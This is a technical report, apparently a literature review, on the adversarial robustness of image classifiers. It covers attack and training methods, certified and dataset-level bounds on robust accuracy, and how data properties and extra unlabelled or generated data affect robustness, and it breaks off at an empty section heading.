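# Improving adversarial robustness through data and training, and estimating from a dataset how robust a classifier can be

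## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust, and what can be guaranteed?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph, or "malicious" or "harmless" for a file. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters until the network labels a set of examples correctly. A network that does well on ordinary new inputs can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly. A classifier is robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right label despite such changes. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023) mentions an altered stop sign that a vision system reads as a speed-limit sign, and malware that an attacker modifies to evade a detector while keeping it just as harmful.

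Practical research on adversarial robustness looks for data and training methods that make a classifier harder to fool. Theoretical research computes how robust a given classifier is, or how robust any classifier could be on a given dataset. Both need careful definitions, because many published claims of robustness have failed under better tests.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which changed every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step in an 8-bit image encoding. A radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, reports that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. The case is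 more a demonstration than a practical attack, because a standard 8-bit image file could not store a change this small, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out.

The change looks like noise, but Goodfellow and colleagues computed it. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the network gives little weight to the right label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. Their "fast gradient sign method" (FGSM) moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction makes things worse:

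$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss.

Such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. The simplest classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is m, the attack shifts the total by εmn. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072. With ε at 8/255, each value moves by at most about 3% of its range, but the total moves by about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The attack also works on neural networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is because they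 are close enough to linear.

### Threat models and robust error

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, the set of changes that the attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as all valid inputs within a distance ε of the original. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Two ways of measuring the distance dominate the literature. For a change δ with components δ₁, δ₂ and so on,

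$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

Budgets in different norms are hard to compare because each can allow changes that the other forbids. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. The L2 budget lets an attacker move one colour value by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids. But moving all 3,072 values by 8/255, as the L∞ budget allows, gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

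Robustness also carries over poorly from one norm to another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 20 robust CIFAR-10 models under several norms. The model that ranked first under L∞ ranked in the bottom half under every other norm they tried. Under attack, its accuracy was 66.5% at the usual L∞ budget and 9.1% at an L1 budget of 12 (L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes).

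Now the two error rates. Write f for the classifier and P for the distribution that the labelled inputs come from. Clean error is the chance of a wrong label on an unmodified input:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average over P, and the bracket equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Robust error puts the attacker inside the average:

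$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

An input counts toward robust error if at least one allowed change makes the classifier mislabel it. Leaving the input unchanged is always allowed, so robust error is at least as large as clean error. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding errors, and in practice researchers estimate them by averaging over a finite test set.

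Robust accuracy is a curve that falls or stays level as ε grows, but benchmarks usually report only one point on it. A single point doesn't show how rankings change with ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

### Adversarial training

The most obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, giving clean and FGSM-altered inputs equal weight in the loss. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The benefit came from choosing the changes adversarially, because training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

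Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this recipe into an explicit optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, finding parameters for which even that change does little harm. To approximate the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which for the L∞ norm runs as follows:

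1. Start from the input plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to ε, and keep it within the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

The trainer then updates the network's parameters on the altered images instead of the originals, and repeats the process with the next batch. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. This takes a lot of compute, since each update requires seven extra gradient computations.

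Adversarial training treats the attacked images as fixed while updating the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. These are early figures, and the best of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues attacked in 2026 kept 67.8% accuracy at essentially the same budget.

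### Measuring robustness by attack

The 2017 network's accuracy under attack fell from 56.1% to 45.8% only because the attack changed. The definition of robust error contains a maximum over every allowed change to an input, but an attack can try only some of them. If one fools the classifier, the classifier is certainly not robust on that input. If none does, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed it, and the result doesn't show which. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy for the same test inputs.

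Robustness estimated from existing attacks can be far too high. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make this kind of embarrassment rarer. It runs four attacks in a fixed configuration, so that the person testing a defence has nothing to tune:

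- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximises the usual training loss (cross-entropy);
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which depends on the gaps between the network's top scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because a single attack can fail for numerical reasons. When a network puts almost all its confidence on one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to exactly zero, which leaves an attack that follows the gradient with no direction to move in. Against one defence from 2020, accuracy was 89.48% under the first attack alone and 0.00% under the second.

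Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and got lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Adversarial training held up fairly well. For example, the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model released by Mądry's group fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that gradient-based attacks would not do much better than PGD. This was about right for their own network, but it was not a safe assumption when testing other people's defences.

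AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. It gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and the estimate depends on the strength of the attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a shortened version, with one attack omitted and 40 steps instead of 100, and got accuracies about 0.5% above the official ones. Scionis and colleagues assembled a larger set of attacks and lowered the L2 figures by 1.5 points on average across 13 held-out models. For one ImageNet model, the figure dropped from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L∞ the larger set did no better than AutoAttack (it was 0.2 points worse on average), which suggests that the standard L∞ figures for ordinary adversarially trained models are close to what current attacks can achieve. For unusual defences, Croce and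 Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test, and a serious evaluation adds an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence.

### Certificates and dataset limits

Establishing that a classifier is robust requires a proof, since attacks alone can never do so. The literature contains two very different kinds of proof, and papers use terms like "guarantee" and "bound" for both.

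A classifier certificate is a proof that no change to a given input, within a stated budget, alters one trained model's prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a well-known source of certificates, gives L2 guarantees for a classifier that takes a kind of majority vote over noisy copies of the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) writes the condition as f(x̃) = f(x) for every x̃ in the allowed set. The condition does not include the correct label, so a program that outputs "panda" for every picture satisfies it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified. True robust accuracy is at least this high and may be much higher, because failing to find a proof for an input does not mean that an adversarial example exists.

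Certificates give a lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. In Croce and Hein's tests, one MNIST network was proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The gap between the two bounds is 64 of the 10,000 test images, which is unusually narrow.

A dataset limit is proved from the data and applies to every possible classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from pairs of examples that an attacker can make indistinguishable. Suppose a test set has five cats and five dogs, and one of the cats is so close to one of the dogs that the attacker can turn either picture into the same halfway image. A classifier has to give that image a single label, so it gets at most one of the two right, and no classifier can exceed 90% robust accuracy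 on this set. (The "lower bounds" in such titles are lower bounds on error, and therefore upper bounds on accuracy.) *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives limits that depend only on the geometry of the data.

Mądry and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, accuracy against that attack cannot exceed 10%, so the reported 70% shows only that the earlier paper's attack was weak.

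With invented numbers, for one model on one test set at one norm and budget, the three quantities might lie like this:

```
Robust accuracy (invented numbers)

0%        20%       40%       60%       80%       100%
|---------|---------|-C-------|A--------|----L----|

C = 44%   certified accuracy of this model
A = 62%   accuracy of this model under attack
L = 90%   dataset limit, for any model
```

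The model's true robust accuracy lies between C and A. Without any change to the model, a stronger attack can lower A and a better proof technique can raise C. Training a better model can raise the true robust accuracy, but never above L. C can never exceed L either, but A can if the attack is weak enough, as the grey pictures show. If L is already exact, it can only be raised by changing the data, the norm or the budget.

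The gap between A and L is the hardest part to interpret. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between the limit and the best robustly trained networks widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. There may be much better classifiers that no one has found yet, or the limit may be too loose to be informative about classifiers that people can actually train, because it allows any classifier at all.

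### The 2023 survey

This report follows a survey by Xiong and colleagues in covering both how to improve robustness through data and training and how to estimate the robustness a dataset allows. In May 2023 they searched leading venues in machine learning, computer vision, computational linguistics and security, and found 4,359 distinct papers. They selected 71 by hand and added 6 from the reference lists of those papers. From these 77 papers they drew guidelines on data (collect or generate more of it, select features, learn a better representation), guidelines on fitting the training procedure to the data, and methods for estimating achievable robustness.

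The survey covers attacks at test time and leaves out poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. It also leaves out papers on models and training algorithms that do not relate their findings to properties of the data, so its advice on training draws on a small part of that literature. Xiong and colleagues also caution that most of the experiments use only images and that most of the proofs assume very simple artificial data, such as two overlapping Gaussian clouds.

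## Which properties of a dataset make robust classification hard?

Robustness is much easier to achieve on some datasets than on others. On MNIST, adversarially trained networks reached about 90% accuracy under large L∞ attacks by 2018. On CIFAR-10, the best model that Scionis and colleagues attacked in 2026 had less than 70% accuracy under much smaller attacks. Xiong and colleagues list properties that researchers have blamed for such differences, including the number of training samples, the dimension of the inputs, the distance between classes, how densely each class fills its region, and the quality of the labels. Most of the strongest results are theorems about artificial data, and some apply to real images much better than others.

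### Useful features that an attacker can erase

The simplest artificial dataset consists of two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one per class. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input is a list of d numbers, and number i equals yμᵢ plus independent random noise with standard deviation 1. Bhagoji and colleagues worked out the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach on such data, and showed that a linear classifier, which predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum, attains it. Against an L∞ attacker with budget β, the robust error of a linear classifier with weights w is

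$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\beta\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The term w·μ is the average score in favour of the right class. The attacker can lower the score by at most β‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the sizes of the weights. The denominator is the standard deviation of the noise in the score.

Suppose there is one strong feature with mean 2, a hundred weak features with mean 0.2 each, and a budget of 0.2. A classifier that uses a single weak feature is wrong 42% of the time. But the hundred weak features together are exactly as informative as the strong one, since using either the weak features or the strong one alone gives a clean error of 2.3%.

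Without an attacker, the best weights are the means. The average score is then 2² + 100 × 0.2² = 8 and its standard deviation is √8 ≈ 2.83, so the clean error is Q(2.83), about 0.2%. The attack lowers the average score by 0.2 × (2 + 100 × 0.2) = 4.4, and 4.0 of that comes from the weak features. The remaining 3.6 is 1.27 standard deviations above zero, so the robust error is about 10%.

To find the best robust classifier, subtract the budget from each mean and use what is left as the weights. The strong feature keeps 1.8. The weak features keep nothing, so the classifier ignores them. Its clean error is Q(2), about 2.3%, and its robust error is Q(1.8), about 3.6%. A classifier designed for half the budget falls in between:

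| Budget the classifier is optimal for | Clean error | Robust error at budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 3.6% |

No classifier achieves both 0.2% clean error and 3.6% robust error on this data, so clean and robust accuracy conflict. The weak features help predict the class, so a training algorithm that optimizes only clean accuracy is right to use them, but they are small enough for the attacker to erase completely. Researchers call such features "non-robust". Bhagoji and colleagues note that Ilyas and colleagues independently made a similar observation in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (2019).

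Whether a feature is fragile depends on the attacker as well as the data. Against an L2 attacker, the weights that give the best clean accuracy on these two clouds also give the best robust accuracy at every attack budget, so the two goals no longer conflict. Bhagoji and colleagues trace the conflict to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the shape of the noise in the data.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on real images. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image network against L2 attackers of different strengths. Its clean test accuracy was 95.3% with ordinary training, 92.8% with a training budget of 0.25, and 81.6% with a budget of 1. This loss may be avoidable, because people recognise photographs despite small changes, so an accurate and robust classifier for photographs presumably exists. The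 Gaussian example doesn't show otherwise, since its clouds overlap and no classifier is perfect on it even without an attacker. Sanyal and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier papers by Tsipras and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which argued that the trade-off might be inevitable but used artificial data for which no robust classifier exists.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the loss in accuracy to rare examples. If a training set contains one picture of a very unusual cat, a network trained in the ordinary way memorises it and then classifies similar test pictures correctly. An adversarially trained network tends not to fit such pictures. On CIFAR-10, the training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified were disproportionately ones that a network classifies correctly only if it has trained on them.

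### Number of samples

The calculation above assumed that the means are known, but a learner has to estimate them from examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies how many examples it needs. The paper again uses two Gaussian clouds, with means of about 1 in each of d coordinates and noise with a standard deviation of order d^(1/4), so any single coordinate is very weak evidence of the class.

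For 99% clean accuracy, one labelled sample is enough, whatever the dimension. The learner multiplies the sample by its label and uses the result as its weights. Robust accuracy needs far more. Against an L∞ attacker with a fixed budget ε, the number of samples n required satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for some constants c and c′. Below the lower limit, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. At the upper limit, a plain average of the labelled samples brings the robust error down to 1%.

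A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Weights made from one sample are mostly noise, because the noise in each coordinate is of size d^(1/4) while the true mean is about 1. This noise is harmless on clean inputs, where the errors in different coordinates largely cancel. But an attacker can push every coordinate against its weight, and the noise in the weights makes each push more effective. Averaging n samples shrinks the noise to d^(1/4)/√n. The attack stops working once ε times this noise is small compared with 1, which takes on the order of ε²√d samples.

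This explains only why one simple method needs so many samples. To show that no other method would do better, Schmidt and colleagues considered how well any learner can estimate the means from n samples. If n is too small, the best estimate of every coordinate is smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract that estimate from each positive input and add it to each negative one, which leaves the learner no information to tell the classes apart. The same shift works on all inputs of a class and against all learning algorithms. Bhagoji and colleagues later computed the exact minimum error for every n in this model.

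The gap between the number of samples needed for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy depends heavily on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class template slightly more than half the time. One sample is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robust accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every L∞ change smaller than 1, so one sample is enough for robust accuracy too.

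MNIST resembles the Bernoulli model because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues put a rounding step in front of an MNIST network, the network needed significantly fewer samples to become robust. The same step made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. Both results match the predictions of a theorem about toy data.

The experiments also show a sample gap on real images. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could classify its training images almost perfectly under attack, but it reached only 47% accuracy on test images under attack. The network was therefore flexible enough to be robust on its training images, but that robustness did not generalize.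 More training data is the obvious remedy, and researchers have since written many papers trying to supply it.

### Separation between classes

Schmidt's Gaussian clouds overlap. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) shows that the sample gap remains when the classes are only just far enough apart for some linear classifier to have no robust error. For perturbation budgets measured in L2, L∞ and most other common norms, the paper constructs data on which the expected clean error after n samples falls like 1/n, while the expected robust error of any learning algorithm is at least of order d/n. This gap, of order d, is larger than Schmidt's.

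When the classes are exactly far enough apart for the perturbation budget, only one flat boundary leaves enough room on both sides. To find it, the learner needs examples near the edges of the classes, and the number it needs grows with the dimension. Many other boundaries separate the classes well enough for clean accuracy but leave too little room for robustness.

The gap disappears when the classes are clearly further apart than the attacker's budget requires. If a flat boundary still has a margin γ on each side after the attacker has used the whole budget, the robust error falls like Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. This bound does not depend on the dimension d. A simple form of adversarial training achieves it by passing through the examples once and adjusting the weights only when the classifier mislabels an attacked example. The survey says the gap vanishes on well-separated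 data, which is right as long as "well-separated" means separated by clearly more than the budget requires.

These theorems cover linear classifiers, with an extension of the positive result to kernel methods, which draw a flat boundary in a transformed space. Real images fit the theorems' assumption badly. Sanyal and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues showing that the classes in image datasets are already well separated. Bhagoji and colleagues likewise found very large L∞ distances between the two classes they compared in each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is still hard to classify robustly, so distance can't be all that matters. Every picture in one class can be far from every picture in the other while the classes still interlock so that no flat boundary fits between them. Wide separation is evidence that a robust classifier exists,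 but we can't infer from it how many samples a neural network needs to find one.

### Dimension

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its ambient dimension is 3,072, but real photographs do not vary freely in that many directions. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is roughly the number of independent ways in which its data varies. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated it with three methods and got between 13 and 38 for MNIST, whose ambient dimension is 784, and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10. The methods disagree a good deal, but even the highest estimate for each dataset is less than 5% of its ambient dimension.

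Haldar and colleagues argue that the dimension gap causes vulnerability. Part of a network's weights responds to directions in which the training data varies, and the rest responds to directions in which it hardly varies. In ordinary training the second part acts like a constant offset, so nothing in training keeps it small. An attacker can then move an input in those directions. For two-layer networks trained to convergence on well-behaved clusters, Haldar and colleagues proved that the L∞ change needed to fool the network shrinks to zero as the dimension gap grows. The L2 change needed also shrinks, but then levels off.

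They tested this by adding a plain grey border to MNIST images, which raises the ambient dimension (from 784 to 1,156 for a three-pixel border) without adding any information. Networks trained on the padded images could be fooled by smaller perturbations, in L2 as well as L∞. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. As the resolution rose, the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed about the same, but robust accuracy under L∞ attack fell. The L∞ result is partly expected, because a fixed change per pixel adds up to a larger total change when there are more pixels. This effect does not apply to the padding experiment in L2.

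Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion more systematically in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, so that the dimension changed but the content stayed the same. Attacks needed less distortion at higher resolution across a range of networks, including some built to be robust. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks.

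In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated many images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and did the same for other classes. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the generated images of one class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real images of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. If the region a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is probably close to it.

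Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, though even the most robust networks' regions had a far higher dimension than real images. Part of the measured dimension may be left over from the random noise that each generated image starts as, because the procedure stops once the network is confident enough. This would not explain the differences between networks, since all of them went through the same procedure. But the correlation doesn't establish whether low-dimensional regions make a network robust or are a side effect of whatever does.

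### Density within classes

A class is dense if its examples crowd into a small part of the space of possible inputs. The main theorem here is by Shafahi and colleagues, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate it. Suppose all inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and the probability density of a class is nowhere higher than U. (For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1.) Take any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to this class. A random input from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

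$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this comes to more than 99%. A distance of 1 is short, since two random points in the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images are typically about 23 apart. The proof uses concentration of measure, a general fact about high-dimensional spaces.

The bound weakens quickly as density rises. At ε = 1, it drops below zero once U passes about 145, so it no longer rules anything out. Real image classes are far too dense for the bound to be informative. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the cube that a class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution increases, so U grows exponentially.

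According to Xiong and colleagues, Shafahi's group concluded that density predicts robustness better than dimension does. MNIST images are simpler and denser than CIFAR-10 images, and MNIST classifiers stayed more robust even after the experimenters enlarged the images to CIFAR-10's size. The resolution study conflicts with this conclusion, because the same pictures form denser classes at higher resolution, yet attacks on them get easier. One proof that a classifier must be vulnerable no longer applies when density is high, but that alone does not make the classifier robust.

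Local density may matter more in practice. Xiong and colleagues describe several papers in which adversarial examples occurred mostly where training samples were sparse, presumably because a network has too little information there to place its decision boundary well.

### Label noise and coarse labels

If a network learns to fit a cat picture mislabelled "dog", it classifies that exact picture as a dog. This barely reduces clean accuracy, because a new picture almost never matches it exactly. But every other cat picture within the attacker's perturbation limit of the mislabelled one now has an adversarial example.

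Sanyal and colleagues proved this for data that falls mostly into k small balls, each containing a single class and a reasonable share of the probability, when a fraction η of the training labels is wrong. With roughly (k/η) log k training samples, every ball probably contains a mislabelled one. Any classifier that fits the training set perfectly is then vulnerable, on all the data in the balls, to perturbations as large as a ball's diameter.

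Their experiments support the mechanism. On MNIST with randomly altered labels, error under attack rose sharply with label noise, while clean error rose much more slowly. In a toy version built from one "0" and one "1", the adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training points of the opposite class. The network also learned the correct labels first and the wrong ones much later, so stopping training early left it less vulnerable.

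Adversarial training resists label noise to some extent. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, and ordinary training fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. Since 15% of MNIST is several thousand images, the network must still have fitted most of the noise.

The proven effect is much weaker than the observed one. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about balls and proved a similar result for essentially any distribution. By their estimate, the result would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ samples to apply to MNIST, where the effect is already clear with 50,000. They also proved that no general theorem can do much better. On some high-dimensional data, a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy samples and stay robust, because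 the samples are so far apart that the damage around each one affects almost no other inputs. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, showed that adversarially trained linear classifiers can also overfit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible robust error, provided that the perturbation budget is moderate. So the harm seen in real networks must depend on something about images or about how networks learn. The type of noise matters too. Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling mistakes did less damage than uniformly random errors at the same rate.

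Labels can also be correct but too coarse. CIFAR-100 has a hundred fine classes grouped into broader ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the broad classes and another on the fine classes, both without adversarial training. To get broad predictions from the second network, they added its scores within each broad class. The network trained on fine labels had lower error under attack at every budget they tried. They suggest that a network can fit coarse labels with simple boundaries that pass close to the data, while fitting fine labels requires learning what distinguishes the subgroups.

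## Does more data, real or generated, make a model more robust?

Adding real or generated data makes models much more robust on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training on the 50,000 original images gives one large network about 57% robust accuracy, and adding 50 million generated images raises this to about 71%. Later evidence has mostly supported Xiong and colleagues' advice to collect or generate more data. The gains have been smaller on larger datasets and depend heavily on which images are added. Robust accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

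### Labels matter less than images

Schmidt's theorem calls for many more labelled samples, and labels are expensive. In 2019 two groups independently found that most of the extra images don't need labels from people. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call their method robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without any attacks.
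2. Run it on the unlabelled images and record its predictions, called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, treating the pseudo-labels as correct. A weight sets how much the pseudo-labelled images count.

The first classifier isn't robust, but it doesn't have to be, because it only labels unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, it labels about 96% of them correctly.

Even a much worse first classifier can be good enough. In Schmidt's Gaussian model, the final weights are the average of each input multiplied by its pseudo-label. Suppose two-thirds of the pseudo-labels are right. Each right one contributes the class mean μ and each wrong one contributes −μ, so the average is a third of μ, plus noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Since a linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights, a third of μ works as well as μ. Carmon and colleagues prove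 that this method needs as many unlabelled inputs as Schmidt's setting needs labelled ones, up to a constant factor (72 in their proofs, though such constants are usually loose). *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single labelled example is enough to start the process.

Uesato and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on Gaussian data. Robust error is at most the sum of two terms:

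$$R_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\; R(f)+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\}\Big]$$

The first is the clean error, which requires labels to measure. The second is the chance that an attacker can change the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct, and it can be estimated without labels. The second is also the larger problem, accounting for at least 41 of the 54 points of robust error in the network that Mądry and colleagues trained.

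Uesato and colleagues tested how well unlabelled images can substitute for labelled ones by keeping the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removing them from 32,000 others. Under a fairly weak 20-step attack, robust accuracy was 32.5% with the labelled images alone, 54.1% with the unlabelled ones added, and 55.5% with all the labels restored. In a separate experiment, they deliberately worsened the classifier that assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, adding the images raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points.

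This is consistent with the damage from label noise described earlier, because adversarial training resists wrong labels better than ordinary training does, and the alternative here is having no extra images.

Carmon and colleagues ran a similar check on the SVHN house numbers at a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy rose from 75.3% with the 73,000 core training images to 86.0% when they added 531,000 unlabelled ones. Using the true labels for the added images raised it by only another 0.4 points.

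### Irrelevant images can do harm

In these experiments, the unlabelled images came from the same dataset as the labelled ones. To get more data for CIFAR-10, both groups used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web search results. CIFAR-10 is a small, hand-labelled subset of this collection, and most of the collection's images show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" and used it to select 500,000 extra images. Their network reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, against 55.4% for TRADES, a leading variant of adversarial training, without the extra images. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The extra images improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training. When the last step used ordinary training on the same images, clean accuracy was 96.4% but robust accuracy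 was zero.

Uesato and colleagues filtered web images by search term and by the confidence of a ten-class classifier, with less encouraging results. With 200,000 extra images, a 34-layer network improved on TRADES by 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.8 points, to 53.4%, under a stronger one. With 500,000 images, accuracy under the stronger attack fell to 49.0%, below what TRADES achieved with no extra images. They attribute the drop to the larger share of irrelevant images. This explanation is supported by a controlled comparison in which unlabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself gave 5.5 points more than the same number from the web collection.

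Carmon and colleagues still saw noticeable gains when half of their extra images were random, so irrelevant data doesn't always eliminate the benefit. The two groups also used different training methods, so data selection may not explain all of their disagreement.

The rise in clean accuracy matters because adversarial training usually lowers it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that pseudo-labels make the robust model match the accurate model's predictions over more of the data distribution. This implies that some of the apparent conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from a shortage of data.

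### Generated images

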